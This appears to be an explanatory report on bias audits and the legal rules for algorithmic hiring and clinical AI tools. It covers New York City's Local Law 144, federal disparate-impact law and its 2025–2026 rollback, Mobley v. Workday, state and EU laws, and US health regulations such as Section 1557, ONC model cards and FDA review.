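The city can fine only the employer or employment agency for a missing audit. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool but has no duty to. *Auditing Work* attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's authority, since vendors are often based elsewhere.

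### What the law leaves out

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and an employer can keep using a tool after a very poor result. In one sample audit in the city's rules, an imaginary employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 25% of the 12 Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. White men have a ratio of 0.47. The rules include these figures to show how to do the calculations, with no comment on the results. An employer that published such results would have met the law's audit requirement, although it might still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

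Age and disability are also missing. A tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have perfect ratios if its selection rates were equal across sex and race. A critic quoted by Fortune in 2021 objected to these omissions and said a late change had weakened the bill so that it effectively required employers only to comply with existing civil rights law. Auditors are free to test for other groups, but employers have little reason to pay for it.

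The audit also doesn't cover the tool's accuracy or whether it measures anything relevant to the job. A comment published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection during the rulemaking argued that bias "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid. The final rules still require only the ratios, so applicants who read the summary can't tell whether the tool that assessed them predicts job performance.

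### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for evidence that 391 employers were following the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The figures suggest, but don't prove, that most employers ignored the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an automated tool, might use one that it believes the law doesn't cover, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which is true, a problem the paper calls "null compliance". Anywhere from none to all of the 373 employers with no audit report could be violating the law. The missing notices are also ambiguous, because employers can send them privately by email or post.

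The law doesn't require employers without an audit to publish whether they use a tool or how much weight they give its output, so the investigators could not have solved this by checking more employers. If these employers had to state briefly either that they use no such tool, or which tool they use and why it is exempt, the city could check their statements and penalise false ones.

### Why people in the field judged it ineffective

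*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, out of 42 people invited, conducted between July and December 2023. It concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of audits.

Publishing an audit doesn't stop an employer from using a biased tool. Supporters of New York City's law expected published audits to help applicants make informed choices and to put pressure on employers' reputations, which would lead employers to demand fairer tools. But applicants have little power to respond. Someone who needs a job may apply whatever the impact ratio is, and has no guarantee of another way to be assessed.

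The researchers also blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The city says its second draft changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", but its final version expanded the part about machine learning and AI. That expansion makes little difference to an employer that says its tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision. Of the 46 comments on the second draft, 20 came from audit firms, employment law firms, developers and job platforms, and 13 came from civil society organisations, while labor unions were poorly represented.

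Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Its rules require an auditor to be independent of the employer and the vendor but do not require any particular qualification.

The interviews cover only the first six months of enforcement, when people were still learning the rules. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented on the draft rules. The researchers' account of lobbying and data access therefore warrants some caution. Their criticisms of the law's design are easier to verify against the rules, which set no minimum ratio and let employers decide whether the law covers their tools.

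### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, published a review of how well the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. State auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints, and three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a consultancy's summary of the review, that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

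Lost calls probably explain only part of the shortage of complaints. If only a quarter got through, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of this size. Applicants may also lack the information they need to complain. Under the department's guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool and a description of any notice provided. Applicants who never received a notice have the best grounds for complaint but are the least likely to know that an employer used a tool.

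The state auditors also repeated a department review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

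The 17 violations are only potential, and a single company could account for more than one, so they don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Every company in the sample had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that failed to publish a required audit, which is the most serious possible violation. It does show that the department missed problems visible in documents it had already examined.

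Six months earlier, Commissioner Mayuga had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the department had received few complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

The state made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten in full and one in part. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, closer work with the technology office, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations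 the state had identified, though it said it might review some of them.

The department defended this by citing its limited resources and saying it had no evidence of widespread violations. Limited resources are a fair reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, because an agency that waits for complaints will find few violations, however many there are, if the people affected don't know they have grounds to complain. Better complaint handling is useful, but for this law, the recommendation the department refused, to search for violations, would probably have made more difference.

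### The case for the law

Despite its gaps, the law created the first public record of bias audits of hiring tools. More than 100 audits were public by November 2024. Before the law, vendors could choose what to publish, and pymetrics reported an average ratio across 60 models. Under the law, BABL AI's audit of pymetrics had to give numbers and rates for each group. Readers can see from those figures the effect of leaving out a small group and the contradictory totals for men and women.

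An auditor who leaves out a small category must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. Auditors must also report results for combinations of race and sex, so an employer cannot hide a poor result for Black women behind better ones for Black men and white women. Because every auditor has to calculate the same basic ratios, readers can roughly compare audits. The state auditors could find those 17 potential violations because the companies had to put their results online.

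However, the public record is probably too favorable, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law applies. An employer with a poor result has good reason to look for an exemption, since the published table could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination. Suppose 100 employers use similar tools, and 30 of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group. If 35 of the 70 employers with better results publish an audit but only 5 of the other 30 do, then 12.5% of the published audits will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 30% of all the tools.

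### Changes in 2026

The main change in 2026 was at the department itself. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a much more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the department's budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division, which could help with the technical expertise that Mayuga said it lacked. Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he is emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

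Most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes, though, concern prices, subscriptions and other consumer matters. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144, and the Council does not appear to have amended the law.

The New York City Council did pass a related measure, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which became law in January without the mayor's signature. It orders the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. It places no new duties on private employers and sets no deadline for finishing the study.

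Hoodline reported in May on a more ambitious bill to create a city office for AI oversight. The office would run an online complaint portal, educate the public and recommend enforcement action to other agencies. The portal would avoid the misdirected phone calls, but applicants could still report a tool only if they knew an employer had used it.

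## Other law on discrimination by hiring tools

New York City requires an audit but sets no standard that a tool has to meet. Discrimination law elsewhere in the United States generally bans certain results but lets employers decide whether to check for them.

The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts apply it to both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group without adequate justification. Few rejected applicants could prove that an employer or vendor meant a tool to discriminate, so disparate impact is usually the more promising claim.

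### The three steps of a claim

The Justice Department office that advises the government on legal questions set out the steps in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that argues for narrowing all of them:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
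3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

Suppose a delivery company's screening tool advances 300 of 600 white applicants and 105 of 300 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, the impact ratio is 0.70 and z is about 4.3, which would normally be enough for the first step. The company presents a study in which people with higher scores made fewer delivery errors. But one part of the tool is a reaction-time game, and an expert for the applicants shows that the scores predict errors equally well without it. Without the game, the selection rates would be 49% and 44%, a ratio of 0.90. If the company refuses to drop the game, it could lose at the third step.

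At the first step, applicants can't rely only on a gap in who gets hired. If the company also interviews them, they have to show that the gap arises at the tool rather than at the interview. The statute makes an exception where the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, which could help applicants challenge a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court created liability for unintentional employment discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a standardized intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were illegal regardless of intent.

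In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contained the four-fifths rule and treated a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it. An employer could validate a procedure by showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that it samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job needs.

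The Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) by requiring the applicant to identify the specific practice responsible for a disparity and to disprove the employer's business reason. Congress reversed the second requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made the employer prove business necessity. The act also banned adjusting test scores by race.

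### Why employers run audits that federal law doesn't require

Title VII has never required a bias audit, but an employer can't know whether it needs a defense until it has compared outcomes across groups. The Guidelines added another incentive to make that comparison, because an employer that found no adverse impact didn't have to validate its selection procedure. Validation could be demanding. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance.

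If an audit shows a ratio of 0.70 and the employer keeps using the tool, a rejected applicant's lawyer may obtain the results and use them in court. This risk gives employers and vendors a reason to commission audits through their lawyers and keep the results confidential, so federal law encourages private testing much more than publication.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In a press release, the Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since an employer can rebut the presumption by proving business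 necessity.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the Title VII provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office answered on June 9, 2026, that they were not.

#### The Justice Department's argument

T. Elliot Gaiser and Joshua Craddock, who signed the opinion, argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. Gaiser and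 Craddock reason that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, so it also bars the government from pressuring employers to do so.

They don't conclude that the statute is void. Instead, they interpret it as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, following *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited voting-rights claims in a similar way. Their reading changes each step of a claim:

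| Step | The opinion's reading | The delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant must plead and prove that the specific practice caused it | The applicants need evidence about the tool itself from the start |
| Business necessity | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful, and tests are presumed to be job-related | The company probably wins without its study |
| Alternative | It must work equally well, including on cost | The applicants lose if removing the game is expensive, or if its effect on accuracy is reasonably debatable |

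Gaiser and Craddock also declare the Guidelines' validation requirements unlawful. They still allow statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and they do not address age discrimination because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

#### Objections to the argument

The text of the statute is a problem for this reading. Gaiser and Craddock describe the third step as a refusal to adopt "[an equally effective] alternative employment practice", but they added the words in brackets. They take the requirement, including its reference to costs, partly from *Wards Cove*. In the 1991 Act, Congress tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as of June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. In their favor, the Court in that case was quoting a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined.

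*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the idea that disparate impact is only a way to detect intent, since Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. Gaiser and Craddock respond that the finding was doubtful. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make intent plausible, but the Court didn't base its decision on intent. If applicants had to show probable intent, disparate impact would add little to the existing ban on intentional discrimination.

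The opinion also relies on the claim that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. That may be true if any difference counts, but it is much less true by the tests auditors use. For instance, most of the pymetrics positions passed when Bommasani and colleagues tested them.

The worry about pressure on employers is more convincing. An employer that fears the four-fifths rule may aim for a ratio of 0.8, whether or not its tool measures anything useful. But unlike New Haven, a software vendor can compare several versions of a tool before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result already earned. Gaiser and Craddock might still object, because they regard even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, their view would make it risky to drop the reaction-time game because of an audit,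 although the statute's third step penalizes employers for refusing to make such changes.

#### The votes of December 2026

After the opinion, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines on July 6, the law firm Ogletree reported. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

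SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on December 9 that the EEOC had approved the final rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on December 8 and that disparate-impact liability itself remains.

The four-fifths rule has therefore lost the support of the agency most closely associated with it. Auditors can still use it as a convention, and New York's rules still require audits to report impact ratios. Employers also lose some protection, because under the Guidelines federal agencies generally did not treat a ratio of 0.8 or more as evidence of adverse impact. An applicant may now find it easier to base a case on a ratio of 0.9 if the difference in selection rates is statistically significant.

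Also on December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. The requirement dated from 1966 and applied to tens of thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

Lucas argued that the reports were unnecessary for enforcement and that they encouraged companies to hire and promote by race and sex, in some cases by paying managers to meet diversity targets (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026)). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The EEOC can still subpoena such data during an investigation, but Karla Gilbride, its general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports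 had helped the agency decide quickly which employers to investigate.

Gilbride's point seems stronger, because a subpoena is useful only after an investigator has chosen a target. Losing the reports matters less for auditing a particular tool, because they counted employees and not applicants, so nobody could have used them to calculate a tool's selection rates.

Some states and cities still collect workforce data. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*, written when the change was still a proposal, lists California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City. Illinois bases its requirement on the federal form, and New York City uses the form's categories in its bias audits, so both may eventually need to define their own categories.

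### What survives

The disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are still law, and an executive order or an agency vote cannot repeal them. Rejected applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC. Judges don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, although they may find it persuasive. The EEOC's views have carried less weight in court since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. That weakens the authority of both the old Guidelines and the decision to withdraw them.

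The Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission, which no longer exists, also adopted the Guidelines in 1978. The EEOC's vote doesn't by itself repeal their versions. Those versions probably matter little while the president opposes disparate-impact enforcement, but a later administration could use them.

The practical change is who pays for a case. An agency can investigate thousands of decisions at public expense, but an applicant usually knows about one rejection and needs lawyers and statisticians willing to work for years before being paid.

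### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case of this kind concerns Workday, a California company whose human resources software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers, and it was unclear whether discrimination law applied to Workday, which wasn't the company hiring for the jobs he applied for.

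Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed because the law also covers an employer's agents. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, Lin found it plausible that customers had delegated the job of advancing and rejecting candidates to Workday. The ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically, so a vendor might escape liability if its tool only displays information rather than rejecting people outright.

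In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government, the judge thought that the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on this group, and that the applicants could address it with common evidence even though employers gave the system's recommendations different weight.

The common evidence may be harder to interpret than this suggests, because pooling selection rates across many jobs can hide a disparity or create the appearance of one. Analyzing each position separately would help settle the question.

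In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, a sex discrimination claim under Title VII, and claims under California law (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by applicants. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts outside California had ruled that way. Lin rejected the argument in March. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes that order as minor because it only decided which claims could continue.

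Three later rulings appear in the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*:

- On June 1, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company didn't have to hand them over.
- On June 22, Lin allowed the claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also reported this decision.
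- On July 6, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. This appears to be the latest significant ruling.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The June 1 ruling may matter most to auditors, because it suggests that a vendor can test its tool through its lawyers and keep the results from the people suing it. Privilege generally covers confidential legal work but not the underlying facts, so the applicants may still be able to get records of who applied and who was rejected, and pay for their own analysis.

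The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover Mobley's age claim. New York City's required audits don't cover age either, so a vendor could pass them all and still lose a case like his. But defendants have an easier defense under federal age law than under Title VII, because they can justify a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, without proving business necessity.

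### State laws and bias tests

Colorado, California and Illinois regulate hiring tools but, unlike New York City, don't require employers to commission and publish a bias audit.

| State | Must an employer test the tool for bias? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No | A 2026 law replaced a stricter one before it took effect |
| California | No, but testing can count as evidence | Discrimination law covers automated tools and employers' agents |
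| Illinois | No | Bans AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires notice |

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies using AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete regular impact assessments. The assessments would have made employers record what they knew about a tool's risks. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that dropped the assessments.

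In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 allow a court to consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. The court can also consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them. Employers can legally choose not to test, but an applicant can use the lack of testing against them. Employers must also keep data from automated tools for four years, which a later auditor can analyze.

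A company that tests a hiring tool through its lawyers can't normally rely on favorable results in court while keeping the rest of the testing secret. It may therefore have to choose between using the audit as a defense and protecting it as privileged, and it may have to decide how to set up the testing before it knows the results.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Like Title VII, the law gives employers a reason to test their tools for discrimination but does not require them to do so.

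An older Illinois law is more like an audit requirement. An employer that relies only on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person must report each year the race and ethnicity of the people it advances and rejects. A state agency checks the figures for racial bias. Employers can avoid the duty to report by having a person take part in the choice.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the tool before anyone is harmed. Its AI Act classes most systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with systems for decisions on promotion, dismissal and performance. The main duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, which must:

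- assess and reduce risks to people's rights throughout the system's life
- examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or correct them
- document how the system works and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups
- design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it.

Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell workers and applicants about its use. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers don't have to. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

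The EU AI Act is broader than New York's law but less specific about measurement. It sets no metric or minimum ratio, and providers of hiring systems check their own compliance without an outside auditor. Regulators can demand a provider's documentation, but providers don't have to publish selection rates for each group, so a rejected applicant would struggle to compare two tools. Separate EU laws on indirect discrimination work much like US disparate impact law, in that an employer must justify a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

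The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also widened access to sensitive data for bias testing, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems. Tools already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make older systems comply by a later deadline. A vendor could therefore sell a hiring tool in 2027 and have no duty under these provisions to examine its data for bias until it significantly changes the tool's design.

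## What is required of clinical AI

No federal law requires US hospitals to commission bias audits of clinical tools, whereas New York City requires employers that use hiring software to commission them. Several sets of rules cover parts of the problem, but they apply to different organizations and mostly require less than an audit.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Measuring results by group | Status in December 2026 |
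|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals, clinics and insurers | Not expressly required | In force |
| Health software certification | Developers of patient record software | Developers had to disclose fairness results | Requirement ends on December 28 |
| FDA device review | Manufacturers | Recommended, and required for a few device types | In force |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospitals | Recommended | Voluntary |
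| EU device law | Manufacturers | Not expressly required | In force, with AI Act duties to follow |

### The Section 1557 rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about "patient care decision support tools", which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) gives in full. It has three parts:

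1. A hospital or other covered organization must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first part took effect in July 2024 and the other two on May 1, 2025. The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including paper checklists. According to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, it also covers tools that determine eligibility, but not those for scheduling or medical coding. National Law Review adds staffing to the exclusions, provided the activity is unrelated to clinical decisions. The rule therefore doesn't require a hospital to examine its hiring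 software. It may not require a hospital to examine a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments either, although double-booking those patients could make some groups wait longer.

The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, not on the outputs that a bias audit measures. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did not use race, so a hospital looking for race variables would have missed it. But the algorithm used age and sex, which would have brought it under the rule anyway. The third part then refers to the risk of discrimination in general, so the hospital should have considered race too. Most clinical models use age or sex, so the rule is broader than it first appears. But a hospital could easily read it as a duty to check only the characteristic that the tool uses.

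#### What counts as a reasonable effort

The rule itself does not define "reasonable efforts". When HHS published it, the department listed some factors that it would consider:

- the organization's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it
- whether the developer had warned it about possible discrimination
- whether it had a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers or following the medical literature.

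HHS also expected race variables to need closer scrutiny than age, which more often has a sound clinical reason.

Under these factors, a hospital could probably comply by listing its tools, questioning vendors, training staff and writing a policy on when to override a score. Auditing its own patients' results would be stronger evidence of effort, but the rule doesn't require it. This flexibility is practical because a rural clinic will never have enough records to measure a model's sensitivity precisely in each group, but it also lets a large hospital with plenty of records skip the audit.

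The rule applies to organizations that receive federal money, which may not include a software vendor. A hospital is still responsible for how it uses a model even if the vendor refuses to explain how the model works.

#### Whether the rule still stands

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the rule on decision support tools, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by race, color, national origin, age and disability, and the unaffected parts of the ban on sex discrimination.

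It is less clear how actively HHS will enforce the rule. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that the department had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganizing, which made its intentions harder to judge. The department can order an organization to remedy discrimination, and it can begin to suspend or end federal funding, including when an organization fails to hand over information.

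In July 2026, HHS announced a change that may matter more, the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. LeadingAge, an association of aging services providers, reports that the change took effect immediately, without notice and comment.

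The change did not amend the rule on decision support tools. But Section 1557 bans discrimination on the grounds covered by Title VI and borrows its enforcement procedures, so HHS may now decide that the ban covers racial discrimination through a clinical tool only when it is intentional. Hardly any of the biases researchers have found in clinical models would meet that standard. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk would remain, but HHS would have less reason to act on a tool that worked worse for Black patients without anyone intending it. The Title VI change does not affect discrimination by age or disability, which other statutes cover.

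### A label for predictive models

A hospital can't easily check a model without information from its developer. From January 2025, federal rules required certified electronic record systems to come with some of that information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

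ONC required certified software to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive model that the developer supplied. People compared the result to a nutrition label or called it a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, gives examples such as who paid for the model, which patients it was for, what data it learned from and how well it performed. The summary in HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) includes the use of demographic data. Several other items concerned bias directly:

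- what the developer had done to make the output fair and reduce bias
- how well the training data represented the intended patients
- how fair the predictions were in test data, and in data from elsewhere if anyone had checked
- how, and how often, someone would monitor fairness after the model went into use.

This was the closest US health regulation came to requiring a bias audit, but it had large gaps. ONC did not specify a metric or set a maximum disparity, so one developer could report sensitivity by race and another the area under the curve by sex. Developers could mark some items, including the results of outside fairness tests, as unavailable. Models that a hospital built itself or bought from another company did not need a completed label.

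ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) said that the label's disclosures could also help clinicians comply with the Section 1557 rule, and encouraged them to tell their managers and developers, "show me the source attributes!"

#### The decision to remove it

In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The law firm Reed Smith reported that the agency cited a lack of evidence of clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) objected in February, calling transparency "the building block for accountability".

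ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 of the program's 60 certification requirements and revises seven, while the proposal would have removed 34. The final rule still drops the model card requirement. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive models, or regularly review and update that work, as a condition of certification, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, states that the changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

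Nonalgorithmic summarizes the three main reasons ONC gave: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of HTI-5, most of which is unrelated to AI.

The first reason is probably true, but the label's best use is to help a hospital committee decide whether to buy the model. The committee has time to read about training data, unlike a nurse answering a sepsis alert at night. Some of the people who commented on the proposal made this point, and Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal.

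The third reason is weaker. The FDA does not review many of the models inside patient record systems, and the nondiscrimination rule applies to the hospital, which needs the developer's information to comply. Removing the label makes that rule harder to follow. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to write the clause.

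Medicare's WISeR trial uses AI vendors in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Because these figures combine all patients, they don't show whether the AI wrongly held up more requests from one group than another, although the Section 1557 rule binds HHS in the programs it runs.

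### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumors in scans. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no one had to show that the older device performed equally well across races, the comparison alone gives the manufacturer little reason to show that the new one does.

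The agency addresses performance across patient groups mainly through nonbinding guidance. A draft from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test AI devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. A reviewer can also ask for more data before clearing a device.

Some device types have binding requirements, but these don't necessarily concern protected groups. For example, the regulation for software that assesses suspicious lesions in scans requires results broken down by relevant confounders, and gives lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment as examples. The FDA proposed skin-tone limits for pulse oximeters but has no general equivalent for AI.

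#### Software outside the review

A law from 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. A program that lists guideline treatments with the reasons for each would normally be exempt. The law also exempts administrative software, probably including the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

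Sepsis models show how uncertain the boundary of FDA review is. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model without FDA clearance before the agency said in 2022 that software predicting urgent conditions would generally count as a device. In 2024 the FDA authorized an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis. Hospitals could therefore use either FDA-reviewed or unreviewed AI for the same purpose. The agency loosened its guidance in January 2026, which is likely to leave more software outside review.

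#### What the public summaries contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

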